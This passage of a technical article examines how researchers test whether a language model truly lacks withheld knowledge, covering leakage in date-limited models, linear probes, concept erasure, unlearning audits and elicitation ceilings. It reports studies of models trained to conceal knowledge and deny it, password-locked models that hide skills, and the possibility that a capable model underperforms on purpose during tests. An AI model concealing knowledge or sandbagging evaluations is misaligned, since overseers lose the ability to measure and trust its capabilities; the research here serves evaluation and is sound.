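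Liu and colleagues also tried to cause the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models almost certainly had not seen, including part of a Google announcement about a quantum computing chip, and produced up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion weights could complete one of the original texts word for word. Larger models generally did better with the same garbled copies. This complicates weak-to-strong experiments, because the strong student may be better than a small test model at assembling an answer from fragments that a filter leaves behind.

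*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased document can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string. A test for the original would then correctly show that it was missing, even though the student had the information.

### Models trained on old text

A cutoff date seems to avoid the problem of paraphrase, since nobody writing in 1930 could paraphrase a report of a 1936 event. But it requires developers to be sure when each document was written.

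For talkie, Levine and colleagues collected 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to that date have entered the public domain in the United States. To catch later material, they built a classifier that searches each document for anachronistic n-grams and keeps or rejects the whole document. This may work poorly on documents that mix old and new text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. A few modern pages may have little effect on whether the classifier rejects a long book.

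The leak about Roosevelt's presidency became obvious in conversation. The earlier, 7-billion-weight version of talkie named three New Deal laws but dated two of them, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935, two years too late. The answer is still a leak despite these errors, but a test that required correct dates might not count it.

A broader measurement by Levine and colleagues was more reassuring. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how surprising the text was to the model, in bits per byte. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model therefore probably lacks most knowledge of later events. But an average over thousands of events can hide leaks on particular subjects, and the same model has learned details of the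 Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues tested several such models, including their own TypewriterLM, by asking about events before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows how often a model's answer included correct information about the event that was not in the question, whether or not the model knew the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
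|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Talkie, before fine-tuning | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version on years | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models at the bottom of the table leak least, but they also recall almost nothing from before their cutoffs. Their low scores could mean that their training data contained no later text or that they are bad at answering questions. Talkie's chat version recalled about nine of the 1,025 later events. If it recalls leaked events as readily as events from before its cutoff, it may have stored information on nearly 2 percent of the later events. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. It could also be lower,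 because some correct answers may be good guesses from the description. When the scoring also required the right year, talkie's rate was 0.0 percent.

Luo and colleagues had TypewriterLM's training corpus, so they could trace leaks to their sources. Information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into the model from volumes of long-running serials. The library catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913. Outsiders couldn't do the same tracing for talkie when it came out in April 2026, because Levine and colleagues had not released its training data.

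Preparing the text can also introduce later knowledge. Old books have to be transcribed from scans, and conventional software makes so many errors that models learn much less efficiently from the transcripts. Newer systems, built on models that process both images and text, are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. During fine-tuning, the team used one modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to converse with it. They acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter version, for example, talked in listicles afterwards.

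Researchers have built many other models with date limits. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes two families that could be useful for checking absence because their versions can serve as reference models for one another. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. If an early version answers questions about the intervening years as well as a later one does, later information has leaked into its training data. If it does much worse, most of the knowledge is probably missing, though this comparison would not expose a small leak.

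### Unpublished work

Dates do not help when the target knowledge has never been published. In a 2026 dispute, outsiders could not tell from an AI system's discovery whether the system had made it independently or drawn on unpublished human work.

In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a solution "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year working on related equations. By mid-August they had blowup results for two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. They had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex throughout, and Buckmaster said they had uploaded all their drafts to it.

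Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof took a route that almost nobody else he knew was pursuing. According to The Insider's *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»*, he said OpenAI first told him that its model had been given only the problem statement. He said he later learned that a whole team had worked on it, had given the model easier problems first, and had begun after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing the company of theft.

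OpenAI said that it had not accessed the pair's data to obtain the result. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but said this was unlikely. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* notes that the company trains on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out. Buckmaster had earlier asked OpenAI whether the model could have trained on the pair's data, and The Insider reports that he said he got no answer.

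The proof is correct whichever account is right, and its resemblance to the pair's work has several possible explanations. The model may have trained on their drafts. People at OpenAI who had heard about the work may have steered the model towards the same approach. Or the model may have started from published papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had also built on. An investigator would need OpenAI's training data and a record of what its staff asked the model to do in order to decide between these explanations.

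## What can linear probes show?

When researchers can't tell from the training data what a student learned, they can examine its activations as it processes a question. These may carry information that never reaches the answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. If a probe succeeds on facts the student is meant to lack, the student probably knows them. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the student lacks them, because a probe can miss knowledge in several ways.

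### Fitting a probe

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a student can tell correct founding dates from wrong ones. They would proceed as follows:

1. They collect questions with proposed answers and label each pair as correct or incorrect.
2. They run each pair through the student without changing its weights, and record the activations at one layer. A layer is one of the network's successive processing stages, and in a model with 8 billion weights it typically produces about 4,000 numbers per token.
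3. They fit a logistic regression to some of the labelled pairs.
4. They test it on pairs about other organizations.
5. They repeat this at every layer, using a separate set of pairs to choose the layer whose test score they will report.

The logistic regression estimates the probability p that an answer is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w lists one coefficient for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for correct pairs and low for incorrect ones. The probe is linear because it can only add up weighted activations.

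Testing the probe on pairs outside its training set is essential because, with 4,000 activations and 1,000 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

Training examples also matter. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that if researchers simply mark the model's answers to many questions, the correct answers will come mostly from questions the model knows, and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows the subject, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* therefore uses mainly questions the model could answer, and pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model gave when its output was more random. It does not measure how much worse the easier method would have been.

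Researchers could check a student by fitting a probe on facts the student is allowed to know, then applying it to the target knowledge. The probe then cannot learn the target answers from the labels it is fitted on. But a probe fitted on one subject may work badly on another, and researchers could mistake this for missing knowledge.

### False alarms

A probe can score well because it learned the task from its training labels and not because the model knows anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to label each word in a text with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they devised a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags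 had no basis in language, a probe could get them right only by memorizing the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, which can combine activations non-linearly, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high score on the real tags provides little information about ELMo. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

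Memorizing helped these probes because most words in the test text had also appeared in the training text. Tests of isolated facts can avoid this overlap. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that appeared in the test set. For questions about marriages, they also checked that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, because if A and B are married, a training question about A's spouse reveals the answer to a test question about B's.

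A good control probe can use the same shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover a correct answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. With factual questions, one likely shortcut is the popularity of an answer. A probe might favour famous record companies whoever the singer is, so a suitable control would shuffle the correct and incorrect labels among equally famous companies.

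Measuring selectivity is still standard advice, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it, but the measure can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. It scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't contain the random labels. In this task they partly do, because the activations identify the word and the word determines its random tag.

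Voita and Titov (2020) propose a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the version that is easier to compute, the sender transmits the first small block of labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, refit the probe on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

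L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted after i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next one. A probe that learns a simple rule from a few examples makes the message short, while one that has to memorize makes it long even if it ends up equally accurate.

In one of their experiments, accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, a non-linear probe scored 96.3 percent on random tags and 93.7 percent on real ones, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. Of the ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten needed fewer bits to transmit the real tags.

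Description length also relates to the definition of absence. On average, the activations can't shorten the message by more than the mutual information between activations and labels. A question about an unguessable fact doesn't indicate which proposed answer is right, so if the activations shorten the message for such facts, the information must have come from the weights. However, the method needs enough independent facts for a probe to learn from the early blocks.

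Another check is to fit the same probe to a reference model. Voita and Titov used a crude one, a copy of ELMo with random weights in every layer above the lowest. Probes on this copy still reached 95.7 percent on grammatical tags, against 97.8 percent for the real ELMo, so a score of 95 percent would show very little about what the upper layers had learned. For a student with withheld knowledge, the reference should be more similar to the student and trained without the target data. If a probe gets 62 percent on the student and 61 percent on the reference, the student's score probably reflects good guessing.

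### Knowledge that a model does not state

Probes can find knowledge that contradicts a model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models with such knowledge. They fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of true-or-false questions, one set at a time. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was too high by one.

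The team fitted probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored the probes by AUC, here the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful answers. It recovered 75 percent when fitted only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Probes on middle layers transferred best from Alice to Bob, while results from later layers were less predictable. The team therefore recommended using the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95 percent of the best layer's.

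These models were a favourable case for probes, because the fine-tuning included correct answers to the same kinds of questions. Gekhman and colleagues later looked for hidden knowledge in ordinary chat models. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

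For one question, Google's Gemma 2 had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The model's own probabilities put only three of eight pairs in the right order, but the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe did better than every method based on the models' outputs, for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best of those methods by an average of 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2. That method was to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it was correct and measure the probability of a yes. For Llama, it came much closer to the probe than the other output methods did. The apparent amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends partly on how well the researchers question the model.

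On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when the team also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the correct answer's probability was below 1 percent. A random ranking would also sometimes put the correct answer first, especially on questions with few wrong candidates, so some of these cases may be luck. Even so, a tester who relied on repeated questioning could wrongly conclude that a student lacked some of these facts.

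Methods that don't read activations are sometimes better at finding hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The team compared methods that examine the model's internals with methods that use only its text. In every setting, the most effective method was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations.

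### Why a probe can miss knowledge

Burns and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuning on some of their language tasks. A linear probe trained on the strong model's final activations with correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. The probe therefore missed some of what the model could do, although the labels may also have taught the fine-tuned model something new.

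They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and fitted a probe with correct ones. Accuracy rose to 78 percent, which closed 60 percent of the gap. Training on a supervisor's flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. A probe that finds little in a student before a weak-to-strong experiment may therefore find more afterwards, so researchers should test at both points. The weak labels contain some correct information, so some of the improvement may not come from knowledge the student already had.

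A linear probe can miss knowledge that the model encodes non-linearly. For example, a model might have two activations, each either +1 or −1, that match when a statement is true and differ when it is false. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression gives every statement a 50 percent probability of being true. But the product of the two activations is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A more flexible probe could learn this rule, but it would also produce more false alarms.

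Another reason is that a probe reads only what the network computes for a particular input, and a question may not bring the knowledge into the activations. For example, a model affected by the Reversal Curse may show no trace of the link between an opera and its composer when the question asks for the link in the direction the model wasn't trained on. Showing the model a proposed answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did, may help because the input then contains both names.

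Researchers can guard against some of these failures by also probing a model known to have the target knowledge, such as a twin of the student trained on unfiltered data. If the probe works on the twin but scores at chance on the student, the two models differ in what a linear probe can read. If it fails on both, researchers learn nothing about the student from the test.

### A guarantee against linear probes

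One can prove that activations contain nothing a linear probe can use. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every label.

One direction has a short proof for convex measures of error, such as the one used in logistic regression. A linear classifier's average error on the true statements is at least as large as its error on their average activations, and the same holds for the false statements. If the two averages are equal, the classifier makes the same prediction for both, so always making that prediction would do at least as well.

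LEACE changes the activations just enough to make the averages equal:

r(h) = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. S rescales the activations so that their dimensions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and S⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no label.

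Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model. Afterward, logistic regression could not predict a person's gender better than chance, but its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

This guarantee is much weaker than showing that the information is absent. In the example with two activations, the averages for true and false statements are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing, and multiplying the activations would still reveal whether a statement is true. Later layers of a network are non-linear and could use this information. The LEACE team conjectures that no general method can block every non-linear reader without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. They add that a network could in principle encode information cryptographically, making it computationally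 infeasible to extract.

Even some linear scores fall outside the guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can still be useful for ranking when its averages for true and false statements are equal. Suppose an activation is always 0 for false statements, while for true statements it is −1 three-quarters of the time and +3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but if a tester ranks lower values as more likely to be true, a random true statement ranks above a random false one 75 percent of the time.

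LEACE also leaves the weights unchanged. It edits activations while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can recover the original model by omitting the edit. Belrose and colleagues suggest building the edit into training, but they leave open whether the model would then learn to encode the information non-linearly. Unlearning methods do change the weights, and they can be used to test whether a failed probe means the knowledge is gone.

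### Probes on unlearned models

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's layers, before and after unlearning, to predict the correct answers to hazardous biology questions. After unlearning with a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the probes found no meaningful information, and the team concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly. But RMU disrupts the model's activations on the target subject, and those activations are what a probe reads. A failed probe is therefore particularly weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from an RMU model's weights, and further fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back.

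With another method, ELM (erasure of language memory), probes did poorly on the original questions but well on a version with altered wording. A tester who used only the original wording would have missed the knowledge.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measure what unlearning leaves behind in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They compare a model's activations before unlearning, B, with its activations afterwards, U. The label Y records whether a text came from the data that the model was supposed to forget. They divide the information about Y into parts:

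I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

They call the shared part *residual knowledge* because it was there before unlearning and remains afterwards. To estimate it, they fit one logistic regression to each set of activations and push the two to make the same predictions. They then subtract the average remaining uncertainty about Y from the initial uncertainty.

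One experiment measured residual knowledge on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles. The maximum was one bit, because the label was yes-or-no. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, and 0.08 bits after RMU, another unlearning method. It was 0.002 bits in a model retrained without the unwanted profiles. The retrained model is a useful control because a difference in style between the two groups of texts would probably have shown up there too.

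The audit detects whether a text belongs to the forgotten set, but not whether the model retains the facts in it. A model might treat an invented author as familiar without retaining the author's birthplace. To test for particular facts, researchers would have to define Y as whether a proposed answer is correct.

Goel and colleagues' score is a lower bound on the amount of shared information. A high score is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a score near zero can't be the "robust certificate of unlearning" they suggest it could be. Higher scores tended to go with greater success at recovering the forgotten material. A student with filtered training data has no earlier version to compare it with, so researchers could use an unfiltered twin for this audit instead.

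## How much can prompting and fine-tuning draw out?

Instead of reading a student's activations, researchers can try to get the student to state what it knows. They can reword a question, ask it many times or train the model further. The outcome of such elicitation is an *elicitation ceiling*, the best score that a stated set of methods reaches at a stated budget:

C(M, b) = highest score of any method in the set M at budget b

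Suppose a student gets 27 percent of four-option questions on the target subject right with a plain prompt, 33 percent with worked examples in the prompt and 46 percent after fine-tuning. Its ceiling is the highest of these scores, 46 percent. If somebody later finds a prompt that scores 58 percent, the ceiling rises to 58, while a new method that scores 40 leaves it unchanged. Trying more methods can raise the ceiling but not lower it, so despite its name, it is a lower bound on what the model knows.

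The bound holds only if the method doesn't supply the knowledge itself. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator can bring out French it already knows, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt gives it the answers.

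Luck can also inflate a ceiling. On 100 four-option questions, a student that only guesses averages 25 percent, but the best of 20 independent rounds of guessing averages about 33 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the best method on one set of questions and report its score on another.

The strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on correct labels, so it measures only what that one method can elicit. Burns and colleagues say that it intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows", which is true only if fine-tuning draws out all of that knowledge.

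### Prompts

The simplest method is a *zero-shot* prompt, which contains the question and perhaps some instructions but no examples. If the model answers incorrectly, it may lack the fact, or the question may not have been enough to retrieve it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these explanations with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the text of an article up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If the model usually succeeded at either task, they counted the fact as stored. They also asked four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, the two models could not reliably answer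 all four questions for about a quarter to a third of the facts.

Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Of the facts it stored, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Any target knowledge that gets past a data filter will probably be rare too, so plain questions are likely to miss some of it. A tester with access to the removed documents could use the same technique and give the student each document up to the answer. A reference model would show how many of the answers the student could have guessed from the context.

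A *few-shot* prompt adds worked examples to show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, prompts with five examples often did about as well as fine-tuning, but only for the largest models. Zero-shot prompts, which have no examples, also did poorly at most model sizes. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a small model lacks the knowledge, because fine-tuning can draw out much more.

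The team also put the weak supervisor's labels in the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but for the largest students it matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the added confidence term generally did better still.

### Does leakage favour prompting?

Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage makes prompting look more effective than it is. They reasoned that a prompt may work especially well when it resembles something the model predicts will appear in text. A direct test would compare two models whose pretraining differed only in whether it included material on the task. If the conjecture is right, including the material should raise the prompted score more than the fine-tuned score. No published study appears to have run this test, but some indirect evidence supports the conjecture.

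*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected. Allowing for differences in difficulty between datasets, the models did better on the older ones with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. On classification tasks that could not have leaked into the training data, they rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. These were early models, and the comparison did not include fine-tuning.

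Training can remove differences caused by familiarity with a task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that newer models seemed to get more from the same pretraining compute than older ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for training on the test task.

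*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with versions of it that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored about 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one labelled problem and then on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. The gap almost vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage.

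This is roughly what the conjecture predicts, but a model can be familiar with a type of task without having seen the answers. If the conjecture is right, prompts will work worst on a student that has never seen the task. Withholding experiments set out to create such students, so prompting could underestimate what they know.

### Many answers and longer reasoning

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give the right answer on only some attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

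1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gives an answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of giving it at least once in 100 attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, with one attempt per problem and 56 percent with 250.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. On a four-option question, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94 percent of the time. The method is therefore useful mainly for open questions with many plausible answers, and even then the tester needs a reference model for comparison.

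Sampling more answers eventually stops helping. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. When one model answered questions about book authors, its last 200 attempts covered only another 0.3 percent of the total probability. The models may have lacked many of the facts they never produced, but the probe results suggest they had stored some of them.

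A model that reasons before it answers can recall facts that repeated sampling without reasoning misses. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, sampling up to 100 answers to each factual question. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both question sets. For Qwen3-32B, it nearly doubled this share on one set, even though 90 percent of the questions in that set required only a single fact.

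Part of the gain came from more computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the first attempt was 20.6 percent without reasoning and 26.2 percent when the team replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts also helped. The team extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain.

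Reasoning makes the ceiling harder to interpret, because the model may derive an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore measured storage with reasoning off. In models designed to reason, turning it on recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts the models had stored but failed to recall, and at most about 20 percent of the facts they did not seem to have stored. This suggests reasoning mostly helped with recall on these simple questions, but it could contribute much more on subjects where a model can derive the answers.

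### Fine-tuning and hidden skills

Fine-tuning can change how readily a model gives a certain kind of answer, even when prompting does not. It can also teach the model something new, so an improvement may not show that the model already had the knowledge. Large models sometimes need very little fine-tuning to improve. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse.

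Researchers can test how well elicitation works by hiding a skill in a model and trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

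The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions. Fine-tuning worked well when the team had good demonstrations:

- On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.
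- Scores came close to the password score on every task except explaining errors, where a large gap remained. The locked skill there came from a form of preference training that worked better than imitating the reference explanations.
- Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password, though results varied between MMLU subjects. Training on a subject outside the locked set was not very effective.

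Because training on unlocked subjects has a limited effect, a tester who fine-tunes the student only on permitted subjects may fail to draw out hidden target knowledge. Fine-tuning on part of the target knowledge and testing on the rest is safer, provided the two parts are independent.

Poor demonstrations were less effective. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many answers they trained on. In this small weak-to-strong experiment, the models were known to have the full skill, so the gap shows that the weak labels failed to bring all of it out.

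Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using no demonstrations, only a signal for whether each answer was good. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 solutions and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate the very weak Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from. The method failed entirely with a model locked to produce random tokens.

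Password locks may be easier to undo than natural obstacles to recall, because the model was recently trained to perform the hidden skill. In a toy task with small networks, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that success on an easily unlocked model may be due to a weak lock rather than a strong elicitation method.

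In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger lock. They adapted circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's activations on chosen inputs, so that only a password would restore the skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the full skill from these models and from ordinary password-locked ones, but steering, which adjusts activations while the model runs, failed on both. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the models with the stronger lock. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models could not write the code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and found signs that combining methods helps.

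A capable model might also underperform deliberately during a test, which would make its ceiling too low.

### Stored facts that fine-tuning misses

Fine-tuning can fail to draw out knowledge even when a model has perfectly memorized the text containing it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

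When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, they could answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, but their average accuracy on the other half of the people was only 9.7 percent. Larger models, more passes over the biographies and different fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

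Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when the text included five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. It reached only 41 percent when the wording varied but the sentence order stayed fixed, and 70 percent when the same sentences were shuffled five times.

Probes showed why. In a model trained on one biography per person, a nearly linear probe placed just after the person's name predicted the employer barely better than chance. Accuracy stayed low at later positions until the word immediately before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100 percent. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text, including the birth date and university, so a question that gave only the name did not contain enough of that text to retrieve it. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly straight after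 the name.

Birth dates are a useful check on this explanation because they always came directly after the name in the single biographies. Accuracy on them was 33 percent, much higher than on the other facts.

A tester could still have recovered the employer by prompting the model with the opening of the biography, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. Even a resource-intensive method such as fine-tuning can therefore miss a fact that the right prompt would bring out, so a good ceiling on what the model knows requires both fine-tuning and prompting.

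This failure is probably less severe in ordinary language models, because web text describes many facts in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people made it easier to extract facts about others. Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6 percent even with only one biography per person. Prompting and fine-tuning are most likely to fail to draw out facts that a model has seen many times in identical wording, such as those in a standard paragraph that a filter missed on thousands of pages.

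The form of the question matters in ordinary models too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts through a model's training and checked whether a fact that had surfaced in one format appeared in others by the expected point. The fact did so in 72.3 percent of cases for multiple-choice questions, 49.7 percent for open questions and 31.9 percent for sentence completion.

The Reversal Curse also persists. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models with standard training scored near zero on reversed facts. Calderon and colleagues found a 9-point gap between GPT-5's scores on direct and reverse questions, and reasoning reduced it to 2 points.

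### What a low ceiling supports

Researchers might try many prompts, let the student reason, sample hundreds of answers and fine-tune it on part of the target knowledge, and find that it still does no better than a reference model. This result would show only that these methods, at this budget, brought out nothing beyond what a similar model could guess or derive.

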